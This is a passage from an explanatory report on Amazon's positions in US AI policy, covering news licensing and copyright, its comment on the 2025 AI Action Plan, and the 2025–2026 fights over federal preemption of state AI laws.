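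The deal does not mean that Amazon thinks training requires a licence, because the company also gets reliable access to new articles, permission to show parts of them to customers, and less risk of a lawsuit. Permission to show the articles may be especially valuable because an assistant can look up a news story and summarize it to answer a user's question, which the U.S. Copyright Office considers less likely to be transformative than general training. A user who is satisfied with the summary has little reason to visit the newspaper's website.

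Even so, the deal weakens any argument that licensing is impractical for a large news publisher. Another newspaper that sued Amazon over unlicensed training could cite the deal as evidence of a working market. The deal is much weaker evidence about small websites, whose owners might be harder to find and whose articles might be worth less than the cost of negotiating.

Amazon can also afford licences more easily than most developers. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the Copyright Office that requiring licences would favour the richest companies. The Office agreed that licensing is easier for rich companies but did not think this should change the fair use analysis. If courts required more licences, Amazon's costs would rise, but some smaller competitors might be unable to pay.

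The YouTube creators' pending suit over Nova Reel raises the separate question of how Amazon obtained its data. The creators are suing under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which includes the ban on breaking digital locks. If their claim rests on that ban, Amazon could persuade the court that training is fair use and still have to defend how it collected the videos.

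## What did Amazon want from the AI Action Plan, and did it ask for preemption?

In its March 2025 comment, Amazon asked the White House for faster approval of energy projects, access to cloud computing and chips, worker training, more federal use of AI, and compatible international standards, according to PYMNTS. The PYMNTS summary mentions no request to preempt state AI laws, but it is too short to rule one out. Any position Amazon took on export controls, safety testing or copyright is also unconfirmed.

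### Amazon's requests

Amazon said AI would need a lot of electricity and asked the government to streamline nuclear projects and transmission upgrades. It is backing a nuclear plant in Washington state with the utility Energy Northwest, and expects the project to support up to 1,000 construction jobs. The first four reactors would supply 320 megawatts, about a quarter of the capacity AWS plans to add for federal agencies. When Tom's Hardware described the project, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was still reviewing the reactor design ahead of a formal application and had granted no construction permits, so a faster review could bring the plant into use sooner.

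Amazon also has a data centre campus beside Talen Energy's nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In late 2024 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission rejected a plan to increase the power the campus takes directly from the plant. According to ITPro's *AWS dealt major blow in nuclear-powered data center deal*, the commission noted concerns that such deals could "impose costs on other market participants". Talen replied that the deals spare data centres expensive transmission upgrades. The dispute is partly about who pays for the grid, so faster permits would not settle it.

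PYMNTS gives no details of Amazon's request on cloud and chips. Amazon could have been asking for more computing for researchers, more American chip factories or looser export rules, and AWS could profit from any of them. Amazon (2026) reported that AWS was growing 28% a year and that its chip business had passed $20 billion in annualized revenue.

In an interview that February, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, criticized a Biden-era rule on chip exports. TipRanks reported him as saying that without changes, "we're going to basically give up that business" to other countries that could supply the chips. The Commerce Department dropped the rule in May 2025. Jassy's remarks suggest Amazon's view of export controls a few weeks before the deadline, but they do not establish what it wrote to OSTP.

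**Workers.** Amazon wanted the country to train more AI researchers and engineers, and to teach other workers how to use AI in their jobs. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, grouped Amazon with Google as companies emphasizing retraining, while some universities emphasized AI in school and college courses. Such training would give Amazon more engineers to hire, and AWS could sell more AI services to businesses whose staff knew how to use them.

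**Federal use of AI.** Amazon urged agencies to use AI and the cloud instead of running their own ageing data centres. Of its requests, this one is most directly tied to its sales. AWS is the world's largest seller of rented computing power, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Spend $50 Billion to Expand AI Services to US Agencies* (2025). Amazon says that in 2017 AWS became the first cloud provider accredited to handle US government data at every classification level. This accreditation gives it an advantage over smaller companies in competing for intelligence and defence work.

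**International standards.** Amazon asked the White House to promote "interoperability", meaning that different countries' rules should work together. AWS could then use the same test records for a service in many countries instead of repeating the tests for each regulator. In its separate letter about the research plan, Amazon wanted the government to develop standards with industry so that they would be "both practical and balanced", as Washington Technology reported. This does not amount to asking for preemption, because standards can make laws more alike without displacing any of them, though a company that dislikes conflicting rules abroad has reason to dislike them at home too.

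### Other companies' requests on state laws

PYMNTS reports that Uber and JPMorgan Chase explicitly asked for preemption, and that Meta warned that fragmented state rules would raise costs and stifle innovation. It also says the companies share an interest in unifying the "patchwork of state laws", but does not attribute this interest to Amazon specifically. Its brief account of Google's comment covers copyright and government use of AI but not preemption, which Google did want, according to TechTarget's *Google, OpenAI target state laws in AI action plan*. The lack of any mention of a preemption request from Amazon is therefore weak evidence that Amazon did not make one.

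PYMNTS's *OpenAI Calls for Federal Government to Preempt State AI Laws* reports that OpenAI also asked for preemption, to give the industry relief from the growing number of state bills. OpenAI wanted stronger controls on exports to China but lighter ones for democratic countries. Meta wanted an executive order declaring that training on public data is fair use, and opposed restrictions on open models, which anyone can download. Anthropic concentrated on electricity, tighter chip controls and federal testing for cyber and biological risks.

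Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* found that the word "safety" appeared once in the OpenAI and Google submissions and not at all in Meta's. A word count is a crude measure, because a company can discuss testing under the heading of national security, as Anthropic did.

The known parts of Amazon's comment most resemble the comment from Microsoft, another large cloud company, which asked for a modernized grid, data centre permits and worker training. Amazon was a member of AI Progress, which defended training on copyrighted work as fair use in its letter.

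### The published plan

The White House published the 28-page AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. The plan is advisory, but the three executive orders President Trump signed that day bind federal agencies. They cover data centre permits, exports of American AI, and "woke AI" in government.

| Amazon's request | What the White House included | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Faster approval of nuclear power and transmission | A stronger grid, support for nuclear power, and faster permits for data centres | Largely adopted |
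| Access to cloud and chips | Faster permits for chip factories, but stricter enforcement of export controls | Partly adopted, as far as the request is known |
| Training for workers | AI education, retraining and preparation for skilled trades | Adopted |
| Federal use of AI and cloud | Wider access to AI tools for federal employees, and easier purchasing | Largely adopted |
| Interoperable international standards | Exports of American AI to allies, and efforts to counter Chinese influence in standards bodies | Partly adopted |

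These matches do not show that Amazon influenced the plan, because many other organisations wrote about the same subjects. The think tank IFP used AI to sort the submissions and found 1,129 recommendations on infrastructure, 662 on talent and education, and 476 on government purchasing (*What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?*, 2025). The administration had also started some of this work before the plan came out. For example, Trump had already signed orders on AI education and skilled trades.

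The AI Action Plan left out some issues that many commenters had raised. IFP counted 9,313 submissions from individuals, about 95% of them related to copyright, yet the plan contains nothing on copyright. In his speech announcing the plan, Trump said copyright enforcement should not go so far as to inhibit innovation. IAPP also found no proposal in the plan for a federal privacy law or for guardrails on high-risk uses of AI, although many organisations had requested them.

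The White House went about as far on state laws as it could without Congress. It told its budget office to work with agencies that fund AI projects to have them consider each state's AI rules and limit funding where those rules might make the funding less effective. It also asked the Federal Communications Commission to examine whether state AI rules interfered with the commission's work. Under this policy, a state with strict rules on hiring software might lose a federal grant, but its rules would still apply to Amazon and other employers there.

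### Amazon's reaction

Amazon welcomed the plan and said it aligned closely with the company's efforts and investments. Its statement was mainly about energy and data centres, including a $20 billion investment in Pennsylvania. On regulation, Amazon said it was working "at the state and federal level to establish consistent standards" for the secure and responsible development of AI.

This is weaker than a call for preemption. States can make their laws consistent by copying one another, as New York did in December 2025 when it based its law for the most advanced AI systems on California's. By saying it worked with states on standards, Amazon also accepted that they had some role. But a federal law that displaced state rules would also produce consistent standards, so the sentence does not show that Amazon opposed preemption.

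Steve Schmidt, Amazon's chief security officer, had been blunter six weeks earlier, saying that regulation "tends to retard progress" and that Amazon preferred to let industry work out the right standards, guided by its customers, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Executive Says Government Regulation of AI Could Limit Progress*. His objection applies to federal rules as much as to state ones, so a strict national law might suit Amazon less than a few mild state laws.

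### One national rule or fifty

Supporters of preemption argue that companies cannot build AI efficiently under many conflicting laws. Fred Humphries, a Microsoft lobbyist, warned of "50 conflicting approaches to AI safety and security", according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* (2025). OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, said a national standard would especially help smaller companies. The idea is that a start-up has to follow the same laws as Amazon with fewer lawyers. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), a policy group, listed other benefits that preemption could in principle bring, including giving businesses and consumers more legal certainty and making it easier for American firms to compete abroad.

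Some supporters of preemption want it only temporarily. In January 2026, a coalition asked Congress to preempt certain state AI laws for a limited period while it developed a lasting national framework (R Street Institute, *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations*, 2026).

Supporters of state laws reply that Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law, so preemption would often remove state rules without replacing them. Opposition to preemption crossed party lines. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wanted to preserve her state's law against unauthorized AI use of musicians' work, and the conservative Heritage Foundation objected that a ban on state AI laws would stop states from protecting their citizens. A weak federal law might not satisfy critics either. AI Now Institute's *Resist Industry-Written Federal Standards* argues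 that such a law would work as a moratorium by blocking stronger state protections.

The case for one national rule is strongest for model development, because a company cannot sensibly train a separate model for each state. It is weaker for uses such as hiring, where large employers already deal with different state employment laws. A preemption law limited to model development would mainly benefit Amazon as a developer, and its warehouses and recruitment would remain subject to state rules.

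### Attempts to preempt state laws

In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a tax and spending bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. The moratorium exempted laws that helped companies deploy AI, such as those that simplified permits. Senate rules require everything in such a bill to concern the budget, so senators rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband money. A later version would have let states keep general laws that also affect AI, such as consumer protection laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the whole provision.

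Bloomberg Government reported that companies largely left the public campaign to trade associations, including the Chamber of Commerce and the telecommunications group INCOMPAS. But the Financial Times reported in June that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to pass the moratorium. That report relied on unnamed sources and does not show which version of the moratorium Amazon wanted, but it is better evidence of Amazon's preference than the company's careful public statement in July.

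The industry tried again within weeks. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025) named OpenAI, Meta and Google as leaders of the new effort. It also quoted an official of Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Amazon, urging state lawmakers to welcome innovation, but the quote is weak evidence of Amazon's own view.

In November, House Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defence bill, according to Alvarez's *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (2025). A draft executive order with the same aim leaked soon afterwards. Opposition from some Republican state leaders delayed the order for a few weeks, according to Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025).

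Trump signed the order in December 2025. It threatened states with lawsuits and the loss of federal money, and called for a proposal that Congress could turn into law. By June 2026 the White House had not indicated that it had carried out either threat, Fortune (2026) reported, and state legislators had introduced more AI bills than in the previous year. The order had not discouraged them, perhaps because many expected courts to limit what a president could do without Congress.

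In its 2026 legislative proposal, the White House asked Congress to preempt state laws that placed "undue burdens" on AI but leave in place general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children's safety, according to the National Governors Association's *In Summary*. States could not penalize developers when someone else used their models illegally, which would protect AWS from some claims over its customers' conduct. But states would keep control of zoning, so they could still obstruct new Amazon data centres. Representative Yvette Clarke, a Democrat, called the proposal "Written by Big Tech, for Big Tech", Common Dreams reported.

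On 4 June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a narrower draft bill in the House. It would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, and require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would face audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Amazon is not on that list, and it is unconfirmed whether the bill's other duties would apply to its Nova models. Amazon would still have a stake in the audits because it is an investor in Anthropic.

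House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and labour unions and consumer advocates also objected. A safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Stan's *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (2026) reports that the White House meanwhile tried to win votes for preemption by offering to support online safety laws, including age checks and the NO FAKES Act on digital replicas.

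That month, Anthropic told Congress not to block state AI rules without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to Sunil (2026), in *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*. Amazon's position on the draft bill, the White House proposal and the December order is unconfirmed. Amazon spent $17.89 million on lobbying on all subjects, including AI, in 2025, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*.

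The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law in late October 2026, when Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* described a continuing court fight over Colorado's AI rules. A month later, EPIC was arguing that no president or agency could erase state AI laws, and it had contested every federal preemption attempt since the December order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State* (2026).
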